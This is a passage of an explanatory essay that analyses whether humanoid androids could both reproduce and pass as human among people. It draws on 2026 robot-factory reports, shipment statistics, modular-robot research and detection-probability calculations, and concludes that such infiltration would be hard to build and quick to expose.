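Factories do make complicated robots, and some companies now say that robots build them. On 12 September 2026, UBTech, which sells the U1 companion androids, began production at a plant in Liuzhou, southern China, that makes industrial robots from its Walker S and Cruzr lines. Global Times' *Robots building robots* reports the company's claims that the plant can produce a robot every ten minutes and that robots there build other robots.

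Ten minutes is the interval between one finished robot and the next. It isn't the time needed to build a robot, because a production line works on many robots at once, as Mixnews also explains. The relationship is simple:

robots in progress = time each robot spends in the plant ÷ interval between finished robots

The company tests every complete robot for more than four hours. At one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 robots must be under test at any moment (240 minutes ÷ 10), and assembly takes further time. Another Chinese company, Leju Robotics, has published both an assembly time and a production rate. Its pilot line in Shenzhen takes two hours to assemble a robot, according to Shenzhen Government Online, and its factory in Foshan is meant to finish one every 30 minutes. If assembly also takes two hours in Foshan, four robots would be in assembly there at a time.

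Neither figure measures how fast a replicating system would grow. That depends on how long a plant takes to build another plant, which UBTech's plant can't do.

The plant's capacity of 10,000 robots a year is also a planned figure. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days, so the plan seems to assume roughly one shift a day. UBTech announced these figures when the plant had only just opened, and steady production at that rate would be better evidence.

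The humanoid robots at Liuzhou do a small part of the work:

- Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 robots stack and unstack pallets, load materials and carry them around. They have wheels instead of legs.
- Driverless vehicles and forklifts also move parts and finished robots.
- Robot arms, lifting aids and rotating worktables are the main equipment for final assembly.
- Human workers still share the precise assembly work with the machines, according to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*.

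Each robot needs more than 2,000 screws of various sizes. The Vietnamese report *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* describes robot arms helping workers tighten them. By comparison, the seal had to join with five modules, and the magnets fastened them.

UBTech has not disclosed how much of the work its own robots do. Even a large share would mean less than it seems, because most of the work behind a robot takes place elsewhere. The humanoids' contribution is

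their share of the work in the plant × the plant's share of all the work behind a robot

If both shares were 10% (an invented figure), humanoids would do 1% of the work of making a humanoid. Cruzr robots do help to make Cruzr robots, but UBTech could probably replace them with people and forklifts and continue production much as before. Without motors from its suppliers, production would stop as soon as the stock ran out.

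UBTech's vice president, Pang Jianxin, told Global Times that without Chinese suppliers it would be "extremely difficult" to mass-produce complex components at a competitive cost. The suppliers' products include batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings and sensors. 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長* reports that over 93% of the supply chain for UBTech's newer Walker S3 is Chinese. That figure is the whole country's share and doesn't show how much UBTech makes itself. If the remainder includes even one essential part that no Chinese company can make, China as a whole lacks closure for this robot.

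### XPENG's 80 per cent

XPENG opened a production line for its IRON robot in the same month. A finished IRON walked off the line, and the company's founder hung a staff badge round its neck. According to XPENG (2026), machines carry out more than 80% of the line's core processes. This would be a considerable change for the industry, which Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) describes as having relied on small batches and partly manual assembly.

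XPENG does not define "core process", so the figure could leave out jobs such as repairing the line's machines and correcting faulty robots. It also counts processes rather than the time they take. Suppose machines do eight of a line's ten core processes in one minute each, and people do the other two in fifteen minutes each. The line would count as 80% automated, but people would still do 30 of the 38 minutes of work.

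The percentage also covers only work on the line, which Xinhua calls final assembly and which starts with existing components. XPENG designed IRON's three main chips itself, but that doesn't mean it has a plant that can make them.

A fully automated line would still not be a replicator unless it could also make the machines on the line. XPENG's line is further from replication than UBTech's in one respect, because XPENG has not announced any role for its robot, IRON, on the line. XPENG plans to use IRON first for guiding visitors, helping customers and patrolling.

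XPENG designed its production line to finish an IRON every two and a half minutes at full capacity, but has not yet begun mass production. Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled* notes that the company did not disclose the line's current output or how much testing came before the walk. At the designed speed, one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year would produce 48,000 robots, more than the number of humanoid robots that manufacturers shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

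### How many humanoids factories make

That worldwide total was over 38,000, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). Three Chinese companies accounted for about three-quarters of the third quarter's shipments: AgiBot (28.8%), Unitree (26.1%) and UBTech (19.8%).

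These numbers are uncertain because the sources disagree. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts of humanoids for the first half of 2026: more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, 19,100 from another firm, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese companies' robots. UBTech's own total for the half-year, 16,123, is higher than the 9,700 that put AgiBot first in Counterpoint's ranking. UBTech and Counterpoint may define humanoids differently. Only 921 of the robots in UBTech's total were full-sized, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026).

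Some of these robots are androids. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) attributes part of UBTech's rise to third place to its lifelike U1 series. UBTech's share of the quarter's shipments comes to about 3,200 robots, but the report does not count androids separately. Ordinary factories can therefore already make androids in numbers that no self-replicating machine has approached, although these androids would not pass as human for long.

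Very few humanoid robots work where they could make anything. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts manufacturing at 13% of shipments in the first half of the year, or about 2,900 robots, while entertainment, performance, research and data collection together took more than 60%. In December 2026, IT之家 still described factory and warehouse use as at the proof-of-concept stage. The best-documented factory job was limited to placing sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure 02, a robot made by the American company Figure, did this for ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars.

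Shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier. They are growing because investors and customers are paying for more factories and more robots. If they stopped paying, the growth would stop, however many humanoids already existed. A population of self-replicating machines could grow at the same rate, so rapid growth alone isn't proof of self-replication.

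The table compares all the cases. For the two factories, it describes what the plant produces, since neither plant copies itself.

| Case | Parts supplied | What people did | Generations | What was copied or made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose blocks, 1957 | All blocks | Made the first pair and shook the tray | Many possible, until the blocks ran out | Two hooked blocks |
| Chirikjian group's robots, from 2003 | Prefabricated sections, seven in one version | Laid out the parts and workspace | No long series | A small mobile robot |
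| Cornell cubes, 2005 | Complete cubes with motors and computers | Refilled two feeding points | One copy | A tower of three or four cubes |
| Random tiles, 2005 | Electronic tiles | Supplied the tiles and the air table | Copies could act as new templates | A short string of tiles |
| RepRap, from 2008 | About half the parts, plus fasteners | All the assembly | Many | A working 3D printer |
| Xenobots, 2021 | Living frog cells | Supplied fresh cells each time | Up to four | A swimming cluster of cells, not always the parent's shape |
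| Truss Links, 2024 | Complete motorised bars | Controlled the bars by keyboard | None; one robot helped to form a slightly simpler one | A six-bar tetrahedron |
| Robotic budding, 2026 | Complete modules | Steered the parent and started the separation | One copy of each kind | Robots of three and five modules |
| UBTech's Liuzhou plant, 2026 | Motors, batteries, sensors and other components | Shared the assembly; amount undisclosed | None; humanoids mostly move materials | Full-sized industrial humanoids |
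| XPENG's IRON line, 2026 | Components for final assembly | Up to 20% of "core" processes, and an unknown amount of other work | None; IRON has no announced role on the line | A humanoid with 76 degrees of freedom |

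## Whether one system could both pass as human and reproduce

The scenario requires one system that can both pass as human and reproduce. Some robots have copied themselves, but they look nothing like people, and the most humanlike robots don't make anything. Whether one system could do both depends partly on what counts as one system. A single android that built another would qualify, but so might a factory together with its androids, much as a bee colony reproduces although its workers normally don't.

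A designer could try four approaches: an android that builds others by hand, a hidden factory, a body made of tiny shape-changing modules, or an engineered organism.

### An android that builds androids

An android would not need a factory inside it to build another android. If its hands were as good as a person's, it could use ordinary tools in a rented workshop to assemble a copy from commercially available motors, batteries and processors. Hobbyists already build 3D printers this way. The android's closure, the share of its own parts that it could make, would be low, but passing as human would help to make up for that because it could take a job and buy the other parts.

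Money would then set the pace. Suppose that the parts for one android cost $60,000 and that each android saves $30,000 a year from its wages. Then

doubling time = cost of parts ÷ yearly savings = 2 years

and one android becomes 1,024 after twenty years. These amounts are invented and probably optimistic, given that DroidUp planned to charge about $173,000 for Moya, its walking android. But manufacturers shipped over 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, so parts for a thousand androids over two decades would be a tiny share of the market. A shortage of outside parts need not hold this design back for a long time.

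The main obstacle is skilled handwork. Leju Robotics' production line has 24 precision assembly stages and 77 inspection steps, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China*. To copy itself, a lone android would have to do all of that work, then fit a silicone skin and adjust the face until it moved properly.

The nearest existing machines do much less. Mixnews reports that UBTech's Walker S2 can handle loads of up to 15 kilograms and change its own battery in about three minutes, running on a second battery meanwhile. The robot is servicing its own body, but engineers designed the battery for quick removal, and replacing a worn shoulder motor would be far harder. Humanoids in factories were still slower than human workers in August 2026, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). According to Fox News, software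 is the main thing holding humanoids back. If so, this obstacle could shrink quickly, because developers can update the software on robots already built.

### How the two abilities compete

A more self-sufficient android would make its own parts inside its body. Passing as human and reproducing would then compete for the same space, energy and parts.

Space is the most obvious problem. A person who weighs 62 kilograms has a volume of about 62 litres, because the human body is nearly as dense as water. Engineers already struggle to fit an android's machinery into that volume, which leaves no room for a furnace or a lathe, let alone a chip-making machine.

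As for energy, the estimates for NASA's lunar factory, 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts for 100 tonnes of machinery a year, give a rough idea of what manufacturing takes. Scaled down to one 62-kilogram copy a year, the lower estimate gives

0.47 MW × 62 kg ÷ 100,000 kg ≈ 290 watts

and the upper one gives about 7,100 watts. The android would have to supply this power day and night for a year, while a humanoid that draws perhaps 125 to 500 watts runs down its battery in two to four hours. The comparison is loose, since a lunar factory starts from raw soil and an android could start from bought metal, but buying metal would not solve the problem of space.

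The parts that make an android look human compete with the parts it needs to reproduce. Each lifelike feature, such as hair or a wet eye, is one more thing to copy and may need its own tools and materials. A lathe would help the android make parts but wouldn't make it look more human. Lifelike skin may even make the android worse at building, because it can dull the sense of touch.

Much smaller robots face a similar conflict. Lee, Bandari and colleagues (2024) observe in *3D Modular Microrobots* that these robots' motors, sensors and electronics "compete for energy as well as space". None of the robots reproduces, and adding manufacturing equipment would make the competition worse.

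One system can both pass as human and reproduce, as a pregnant woman does. Her body can do this because her cells contain their own manufacturing equipment and food supplies many of the molecules she needs ready-made. The conflict between the two abilities is therefore a strong argument against a self-contained android built from motors, metal and microchips, but not against every conceivable machine.

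### A hidden factory

Leaving reproduction out of the android avoids most of the conflict. Freitas and Merkle recommend keeping replication in a factory, mainly for safety, but the simpler products that result would also suit someone building infiltrators. All 62 litres of the android could be used for passing as human, and the factory could be as large, hot and noisy as its site allowed.

Final assembly doesn't need a very large site. UBTech's plant in Liuzhou covers 14,000 square metres, or about two football pitches, and has a planned capacity of 10,000 robots a year, according to Gasgoo. At the same ratio, a workshop of 140 square metres could make 100 androids a year. Some equipment would not shrink, so the workshop would have to be larger than that, but a rented industrial unit might be enough.

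Storage also takes little space. Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie* describes an automated store at the plant that holds 112 finished humanoids in 65 square metres. The assembly line can also switch between two families of robot without stopping. A line that flexible might make a few androids alongside ordinary robots for sale.

Output can grow very fast when outside suppliers provide the parts. The Chinese company PrimeBOT raised its daily assembly capacity from 10 humanoids to 240 in 37 days, as Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports. If the growth was steady, the doubling time was

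37 days ÷ log₂(240 ÷ 10) ≈ 8 days

By comparison, each factory in NASA's basic plan would take a year to build a copy of itself. PrimeBOT could not have kept up its pace for long, and its growth depended on people, money and suppliers.

The main obstacle is that a factory that makes only androids does not replicate itself. However, androids that passed as human could lease a second building, order machine tools, take deliveries and set up another factory, which could make more androids. The factory and androids together would then meet the definition of self-replication, although neither would alone.

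This cycle would still depend on outside companies for microchips and probably for motors, batteries and sensors. Making those parts itself would require copying a large part of the industrial economy, which would make the site much harder to hide. Even the lower estimate for the lunar factory, 0.47 megawatts, is about the average electricity use of 400 American homes. A hidden network would therefore have a strong reason to keep its closure low by buying as many parts as possible.

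The nearest existing example is UBTech, which sells androids and runs a plant where humanoid robots do some of the work, but there is no evidence that its robots could set up a second plant.

### A body made of tiny modules

A third approach is to build a machine without a fixed body. Self-reconfiguring robots consist of modules that can separate and rejoin to change the robot's shape. Programmable matter would use modules so small and numerous that they behaved like a material, with a program controlling its shape and stiffness.

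In the best case, one body could take on any face and change it later, which would solve the problem of identical copies. Reproduction would also be simpler, because a factory would have to make only one kind of module, and a body that had collected twice as many modules as it needed could split in two.

*Utility Fog* (Hall, 1993) describes the most ambitious version, a mass of microscopic robots called foglets. Each foglet would have a central body 0.01 millimetres wide and twelve telescoping arms, and would span about 0.1 millimetres with its arms extended. Foglets would grip their neighbours to form a solid, and move hand over hand to change its shape. An adjustable antenna on each foglet would control the colour of the surface.

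Hall imagined a fog copy of a friend appearing in someone's house and repeating the real friend's movements. But a person surrounded by the fog would see a synthetic image rather than the fog itself, probably through special contact lenses. An infiltrator could not count on everyone it met wearing these lenses.

The fog would also be light. At Hall's density of 0.2 grams per cubic centimetre, a 62-litre figure would weigh about 12 kilograms. By pulling in their arms, the foglets could shrink to a fifth of their volume and become roughly as dense as flesh, but the figure would then need five times as many of them. (Hall also gives each foglet a weight of 20 micrograms, which must be a mistake, because the uncompressed figure would then weigh over a tonne.)

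The Claytronics project at Carnegie Mellon University set out to build something similar with more conventional engineering. Goldstein, Mowry and colleagues propose in *Beyond Audio and Video* using perhaps millions of spherical robots, each less than a millimetre across, to imitate a person in three dimensions. Elizabeth May reports that Goldstein envisioned billions of these "catoms" forming a copy that nobody could tell from the real person, so that a doctor could examine a patient at home from the office. According to FEMTO-ST's *2D Catoms*, the hardware got as far as a cylinder one millimetre wide and six millimetres long, which could roll along a grid that powered it.

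### How many modules a person would need

The number of modules in a body depends on its volume, V, and the width of each module, s. If the modules are cubes that fill the body completely,

N = V ÷ s³

A 62-litre body has a volume of 62 million cubic millimetres, so it needs about 62 million modules that are one millimetre wide, or 62 billion modules that are a tenth of a millimetre wide.

The size required depends on how close people come. Normal eyesight can separate details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart, or 0.00029 radians, so individual modules would blend together beyond a distance of roughly

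module width ÷ 0.00029

Individual modules one millimetre wide would become indistinguishable to the eye at about 3.4 metres, and modules a tenth of that width at about 34 centimetres. Millimetre modules might therefore look convincing from across a room, but a face-to-face conversation would need much finer ones. Hall similarly estimates that people could not detect the grain if the foglets were no wider than 50 to 100 microns.

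A designer could use far fewer modules by making only the surface from fine ones. An adult has about 1.7 square metres of skin, so one layer of modules a tenth of a millimetre wide would take 170 million, compared with 62 billion for the whole body. Covering coarse modules with ordinary silicone would be easier still, but the body could not then change its face freely.

No existing system comes close to any of these numbers. *Recent Developments in Self-Assembling Multi-Robot Systems* (Bray and Groß, 2023) reports that the largest assembled structure of autonomous robots contained 1,824 Blinky Blocks, cubes that light up and exchange messages but cannot move themselves. A body of one-millimetre modules would need about 34,000 times as many modules.

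Large modules can do more than small ones. SMORES-EP is an 80-millimetre module with wheels, a hinge and magnetic connectors. About 121 of them would fill 62 litres and, by Bray and Groß's figures, weigh 63 kilograms. That weight is almost exactly right for a person, but the assembled modules would look like a stack of boxes.

Smaller modules are weaker or less independent. The 3D Catom, a descendant of the Claytronics hardware, is 3.6 millimetres wide and sticks to its neighbours by static electricity. It can reportedly hold more than one milligram, whereas a cube of flesh that size weighs about 47 milligrams. An arm made of such modules would have to support the weight of thousands of them as well as any object it lifted, such as a cup.

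Lee and colleagues built smartlets, one-millimetre cubes that operate in water and have solar cells, a microchip and lights for signalling to each other. A smartlet floats up by making gas bubbles inside itself, and surface tension pulls it against its neighbours. The researchers formed letters such as "T" and "U" from several smartlets, but had to add some of the cubes by hand. One two-inch wafer yields 64 smartlets, so a human-sized body would take nearly a million wafers.

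The smallest programmable robots are smaller still. Lassiter, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute*, describe machines 210 by 340 by 50 microns in size that measure temperature and change course in response. They could cost less than a cent each, so enough of them to fill a body would cost up to about $170 million. They also have serious limits:

- They work only in a liquid and draw their power from light, which wouldn't reach the inside of a body.
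- They can store only a few hundred bits, and they don't communicate directly with one another.
- They travel at 3 to 5 microns a second. At that speed, raising the corner of a mouth by one centimetre would take between 33 and 56 minutes.
- Each has a power budget of about 100 nanowatts. A body's worth would use around 1,700 watts, some 17 times what a person uses on average.

| Module | Size | Number needed to fill 62 litres |
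|---|---|---|
| SMORES-EP | 80 mm | About 121 |
| 3D Catom | 3.6 mm | About 1.3 million |
| Smartlet | 1 mm | About 62 million |
| Microscopic robot of Lassiter and colleagues | 0.21 × 0.34 × 0.05 mm | About 17 billion |
| Foglet (hypothetical) | 0.1 mm | About 62 billion |

Researchers have had more success at making a group of robots behave like a material, though on a much larger scale. UC Santa Barbara's *How to Get a Robot Collective to Act Like a Smart Material* (2025) describes twenty puck-shaped robots that can flow past each other and then lock together firmly enough to carry a heavy load. Motorised gears round their edges push neighbouring robots along, and magnets hold the group together. Brief changes in the pushing forces make the group flow, and it becomes solid again when those changes stop. The robots all use a light from above to determine which way to push, so they don't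 need to work out the shape among themselves.

Lee and colleagues see no insurmountable physical barrier to shrinking smartlets to 20 microns, about the size of a cell. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), however, calls programmable matter a "far-future ideal" and notes that machines assembled from today's modules are much larger and heavier than machines built for one purpose. This more cautious view seems better supported for a human body, which has to stand, lift and speak in air. Lee and colleagues' argument is about size and power in water, and they don't show that a billion modules could hold up an arm.

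Modules don't remove the need for a factory either. A module with a microchip cannot make another without a chip plant. Hall does not expect foglets to reproduce, and proposes special machines to make the fog, other machines to make those machines, and so on. The shape-changing body is therefore also the product of a separate factory, and is much harder to build than an android with a fixed face.

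### An engineered organism

Biology already combines human appearance with reproduction. An organism grown from human cells could have real skin, eyes and breath, and could make more of itself from food, without microchips or motors. Freitas and Merkle point out that humans have always lived with replicators, from viruses to horses and other humans, and that industry already uses engineered ones.

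The nearest existing examples fall well short in different ways. Xenobots can reproduce, but they are only clusters of frog cells. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The twins are human in every respect, and the edit was a very small change to a body produced by evolution.

Control is the main obstacle. Genes guide brain development but don't encode a secret mission, so someone would have to teach it to each child, and the child might refuse. An electronic implant might give a controller more power over the organism, but children would not inherit it, so every generation would need surgery and a new chip supplied from outside.

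Human reproduction is also slow. If 100 organisms had a generation time of twenty years and each generation was twice as large as the last, the newest generation after a century would number

100 × 2⁵ = 3,200

Faster growth would help, but doctors and neighbours would notice a child who became an adult in five years. The builders could grow adults out of sight in tanks, but they would then again need a hidden factory.

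Such an organism might not count as a machine. One argument that it would is that cells follow the same logic of construction and copying as von Neumann's replicator. Engineers also treat tissue as something to imitate. Otger Campàs, whose work on embryos inspired the puck-shaped robots, told UC Santa Barbara that living embryonic tissues are "the ultimate smart materials" because they can shape and heal themselves.

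But something can share a machine's logic without being a manufactured device. Nobody would call the twins machines because a scientist edited their genes, and it is hard to see why more edits should change that. A body that developed from an embryo would be better described as an animal or a person, depending on its mind. A body that a factory assembled from separately grown organs would be harder to classify.

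If the organism is not a machine, passing as human and reproducing become trivial, since ordinary people do both. The scenario loses most of what made it distinctive and becomes one about a group of people, or something very like people, raised to serve a hidden purpose. The group could not copy a trained mind into a new body, and its members could change sides. Their one advantage over androids is that an x-ray would show nothing unusual. Exposing them would also differ morally from exposing an android, since it could mean detaining someone with the same claim to rights as anyone else.

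### The version that survives

The hidden factory with androids that cannot reproduce is the most plausible design. It needs much better androids and much more capable factory robots, but it doesn't need a new kind of matter or chip-making equipment that fits inside a human-sized body. The android that builds others by hand is close to a small version of this design, since several of them sharing a workshop and dividing the work would amount to a factory.

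If a network counts as one system, anyone who already has convincing androids and factories that can build more factories could combine the two abilities fairly easily. Scepticism about the scenario should therefore rest much more on whether anyone can build either than on the difficulty of combining them. A network would also be harder to hide than a single android, because it has buildings, deliveries and suppliers.

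The version that remains plausible is a replicator only in a weak sense, because it would have to keep buying most of its parts from human companies. It could not copy itself from whatever materials were around it, as gray goo would.

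## Living undetected among people

An android that left a hidden factory would need a home, a name and some way to earn money. To infiltrate a society, it would have to convince the same neighbours and colleagues for years that it was human, not just strangers in the street for a few seconds at a time. It would also have to convince doctors, banks and officials who keep records.

### What infiltration adds to passing

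People who know each other well see and feel things that strangers don't. In *Social contact patterns in the United Kingdom following the COVID-19 pandemic*, Goodfellow, Quilty and colleagues (2026) asked 13,238 people to record everyone they touched or spoke to face to face on one day in the winter of 2024–25. Contacts between people who had never met before lasted less than 15 minutes in 81% of cases, while those between people who met every day lasted more than an hour in 70%. People touched in 27% of contacts at work and 75% of those at home. Even in a handshake, a person can feel the other hand's warmth and dampness and how its flesh gives over the bone.

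A machine posing as a human would also have to imitate bodily needs and functions. Colleagues might wonder about someone who hadn't eaten in front of them for a year. A housemate would notice an android that had to recharge every two to four hours, and a partner would expect it to breathe and turn over in its sleep. If it had a bad fall, bystanders would call an ambulance, and the crew would check for a pulse.

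People would take longer to notice that a machine never falls ill or ages. Five years without a cold could be luck, but a face that hasn't changed in twenty years is hard to explain, and old photographs make the comparison easy.

An infiltrator would even have to imitate human failings. Epstein and colleagues list limits on memory, attention and speed of thought among the traits a convincing imitation needs. The infiltrator would also have to follow several people talking at once, as guests do at a dinner table.

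A machine posing as an adult would also need a past. An adult normally has relatives, former classmates, a birth record and a work history, and employers and banks check some of these. Human spies have invented such pasts. Some of the ten Russian agents whom the FBI arrested in June 2010 had lived in the United States for a decade or more, with jobs, children and, in several cases, false names. But they had human bodies and an intelligence service to supply their papers, and the FBI had still been watching them for years.

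Colleagues can also compare notes. Suppose that each odd habit is three times as likely in an android as in a human, and that colleagues begin by thinking that one person in a billion is an android. Independent clues multiply, so colleagues who pooled n of them would reach odds of

3ⁿ ÷ 1,000,000,000

which passes even odds at the nineteenth clue. Real clues overlap, since someone who skips lunch will probably skip the birthday cake too, and colleagues would think of an eating disorder long before they thought of a machine. One strong clue would do far more. If a single colleague saw a deep cut with metal underneath, the others would not need eighteen more clues.

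### Routine checks on the body

Some ordinary procedures examine the body directly, though few are meant to check whether someone is human. Good figures on how often people go through them are scarce, so the frequencies below are rough.

| Check | What it could reveal | How often people meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical examination | No heartbeat, blood or reflexes | Irregularly; England's health service offers a general check every five years from age 40 to 74 |
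| X-ray or other medical scan | Motors, wiring and a battery instead of organs | Mostly after an injury, during an illness or at the dentist |
| Airport security | Metal all through the body | On most flights, and never for people who don't fly |
| Weighing | A body much too light or heavy for its size | At some medical appointments, and rarely elsewhere |
| Heat camera | Hot patches over motors and cold ones elsewhere | Rarely, except during epidemics |
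| Biometric enrolment | Unnatural fingerprints or eyes, or a face already on record | For many passports, visas and residence permits, often every five to ten years |

A medical examination or an x-ray would immediately reveal that an android was not human. Weighing it or sending it through a metal detector would be less conclusive, because a thin person can weigh as little as UBTech's 42-kilogram male android and an artificial hip can set off the detector. But staff usually respond to an alarm with a search, in which a trained person touches the traveller's body. Many airports also use scanners whose waves pass through clothing and reflect off skin. These waves would probably pass through silicone too and show the machinery underneath.

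Biometric enrolment records a face, fingerprints or irises so that an institution can recognise the person later. It doesn't usually test whether the person is human. But some systems search their records for duplicates, and two androids with the same face or fingerprints would produce a match even if nobody had seen them together.

### Five hundred encounters

A small risk at each encounter becomes a large one when the encounters add up. If an android has the same chance p of detection each time, and the encounters are independent, its chance of surviving n of them is

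(1 − p)ⁿ

An android with a 1% chance of being detected at each contact would have about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of remaining undetected through 500 contacts. Adults in the survey by Goodfellow and colleagues averaged 7.8 contacts a day, so 500 would take about two months. Half of such androids would be caught by the 69th contact, on the ninth day. To have an even chance of lasting ten years, an android would need a detection risk of about one in 41,000 per contact.

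A 1% detection rate is too low for today's androids, since 30% of volunteers recognized in two seconds that Hiroshi Ishiguro's moving android wasn't human. At a 30% rate, an android would have about a 6% chance of getting through an ordinary day undetected.

An android could meet fewer people, but it would have less influence and access. People who lived alone averaged 5.5 contacts a day, and at that rate an android would take three months to reach 500 encounters instead of two. An android that never left its flat might go undetected for much longer, but it would barely have infiltrated the population.

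Rare but decisive checks can be as dangerous as frequent weak ones. The 500 encounters carry an average of five detections (500 × 1%), and the chance of avoiding detection when random detections average five is e⁻⁵, also about 0.7%. Suppose instead that nobody ever noticed anything in conversation, but that a check no machine could pass came at random once every two years on average. Over ten years that is also an average of five detections, so the android's chance of avoiding them all is again about 0.7%. Real checks don't come at random. A healthy person who never travels may go many years without one, while someone with a chronic illness may have several in a month.

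The independence assumption means that the outcome of one encounter has no bearing on the outcome of the next. Real encounters violate this assumption in several ways, some of which raise the overall chance of detection and some of which lower it.

Many encounters are repeat meetings with the same people. *Repetition in social contacts* (Loedy, Wallinga and colleagues, 2024) used diary surveys from eight European countries to reconstruct a week of contacts. Over the week, adults had contact involving touch with only about 59% as many different people as they would have if they had met nobody twice. If the same ratio applied to all contacts, 55 contacts in a week would involve about 32 people. Someone who has accepted an android twenty times will probably accept it again, so 500 meetings within a small circle should be safer for the android than 500 meetings with strangers. But the small circle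 is also a danger because it includes the people who eat with the android and remember what it looked like ten years ago.

Androids may also differ in quality. Suppose that half of them have a 0.1% risk of detection at each encounter and the other half have a 1.9% risk. The average is still 1%, but about 30% of the androids remain undetected after 500 encounters, because nearly 61% of the better half do. An average detection rate can make a mixed population look much easier to catch than it is. After the first few weeks, most of the undetected androids would be from the better half.

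The third failure is that people learn from each other. Once someone identifies an android, everyone who hears about it has more reason to look closely at the next one.

### After the first discovery

A population of infiltrators is much easier to discover than a single infiltrator. If each android faces a constant risk of discovery, then

expected time to the first discovery = average time until one android is discovered ÷ number of androids

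The androids would have to be numerous to do great harm, but larger numbers would bring the first discovery sooner. If each android went undetected for ten years on average, the first discovery among 1,000 of them would come after less than four days on average.

Copies also share weaknesses. Investigators who took one android apart would learn what to look for in the others, and tracing its bought parts might lead them to the factory. If public alarm then raised the risk of being caught from one in 41,000 per contact to one in 1,000, half of the androids would be caught within about three months instead of ten years.

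The first discovery of such a machine might not alarm anyone. Companies already sell androids as companions, so someone who found one in a neighbour's flat could reasonably assume that the neighbour had bought it. People would become alarmed only when somebody established that the machine had been living as a person, with a job and a bank account.

With error rates like those in the mask experiments, a population on alert would accuse far more humans than androids. A much more accurate test would not prevent this. Suppose that one person in a million is a machine, and that a test catches every machine but wrongly flags 0.1% of humans. Then

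humans flagged per machine = 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

A country of 70 million would have about 70 machines, and the test would flag them along with 70,000 humans. Someone who failed it would have only about a 0.1% chance of being a machine.

Security agencies face the same problem when they use lie detectors to look for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies, and assumes a test more accurate than the evidence on polygraphs supports. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it to fail only 39 loyal employees, 8 of the 10 spies pass. The Council called this an unacceptable choice and concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees. Spies in this example are a thousand times as common as machines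 in the one above.

Screening for a rare condition can still work when a more accurate second test is available, as it often is in medicine. The National Research Council points out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test, but a search for androids could use x-rays. Hospitals in a country of 70 million already take tens of thousands of x-rays a day, so examining 70,000 people would be expensive and intrusive but feasible.

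Wrongly flagging people as androids would harm some groups more than others. A test based on stiff expressions would repeatedly flag people with Parkinson's disease or facial paralysis, and a metal detector would flag people with implants. The Council found a similar risk with the polygraph, citing evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups may show the responses that examiners expect from liars. Frightened neighbours might also act on their suspicions before an x-ray could check them, and in the early days of an alarm, false accusations could hurt more people than the androids did.

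### Robots that animals accept

The nearest experiments to infiltration are those in which researchers placed robots in groups of animals and studied whether the animals treated them as members. The best known used cockroaches. Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007), in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, put four small robots and twelve cockroaches in a round arena one metre across. The arena had two shelters, each big enough for the whole group. Cockroaches like to rest in the dark and in company, so they usually end up together under one shelter. The robots moved without remote control during each three-hour trial.

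The robots did not look much like insects. Scientific American's *Robotic Roaches Mess with Real Bugs' Minds* reports that getting the cockroaches to accept them was the hardest part. Cockroaches recognise each other mainly by a blend of oily chemicals on their bodies. The researchers extracted it from male cockroaches and put it on filter paper around each robot, at the same strength per square centimetre as on a living insect. Unscented robots attracted the cockroaches less.

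Smell was one half of the disguise, and behaviour was the other. The robots followed a mathematical model of how cockroaches decide to stay or go. In the model, a cockroach leaves a shelter at the rate

θ ÷ (1 + ρ × ((x + βr) ÷ S)ⁿ)

where x is the number of cockroaches there, r is the number of robots, and S is how many the shelter can hold. The value θ is the highest leaving rate, and ρ and n set how strongly company encourages a cockroach to stay. The most interesting term is β, which says how much one robot counts compared with one cockroach. At β = 1, a robot is as good company as another insect, and at β = 0 it has no social effect at all. A stronger scent raises β.

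When both shelters were equally dark, the mixed groups clearly chose one in 28 of 30 trials, and robots and insects mostly settled together. The researchers then made one shelter lighter and programmed the robots to prefer it. Cockroaches on their own had chosen the lighter shelter in 27% of the trials in which they made a choice, but the mixed groups chose it in 61%. In the remaining 39%, the cockroaches drew the robots into the darker shelter.

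Later work used other animals and different cues:

- Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019), in *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, moved a lure among zebrafish by robot. To win acceptance, it sometimes followed the shoal's choice of direction and sometimes went against it.
- A robot honeybee copied the waggle dance with which bees tell each other where food is. Real bees responded, and the robot could influence where they flew, according to *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*.
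- In the European project ASSISI, robots learned from the behaviour of fish and honeybees and adapted to it. *Constructing living buildings* adds that the robots also passed information between animals in separate habitats.
- Halloy and the roboticist Francesco Mondada went on to work with chickens. Newly hatched chicks set a very low bar, since Nautilus notes that they will attach themselves to almost any moving object.

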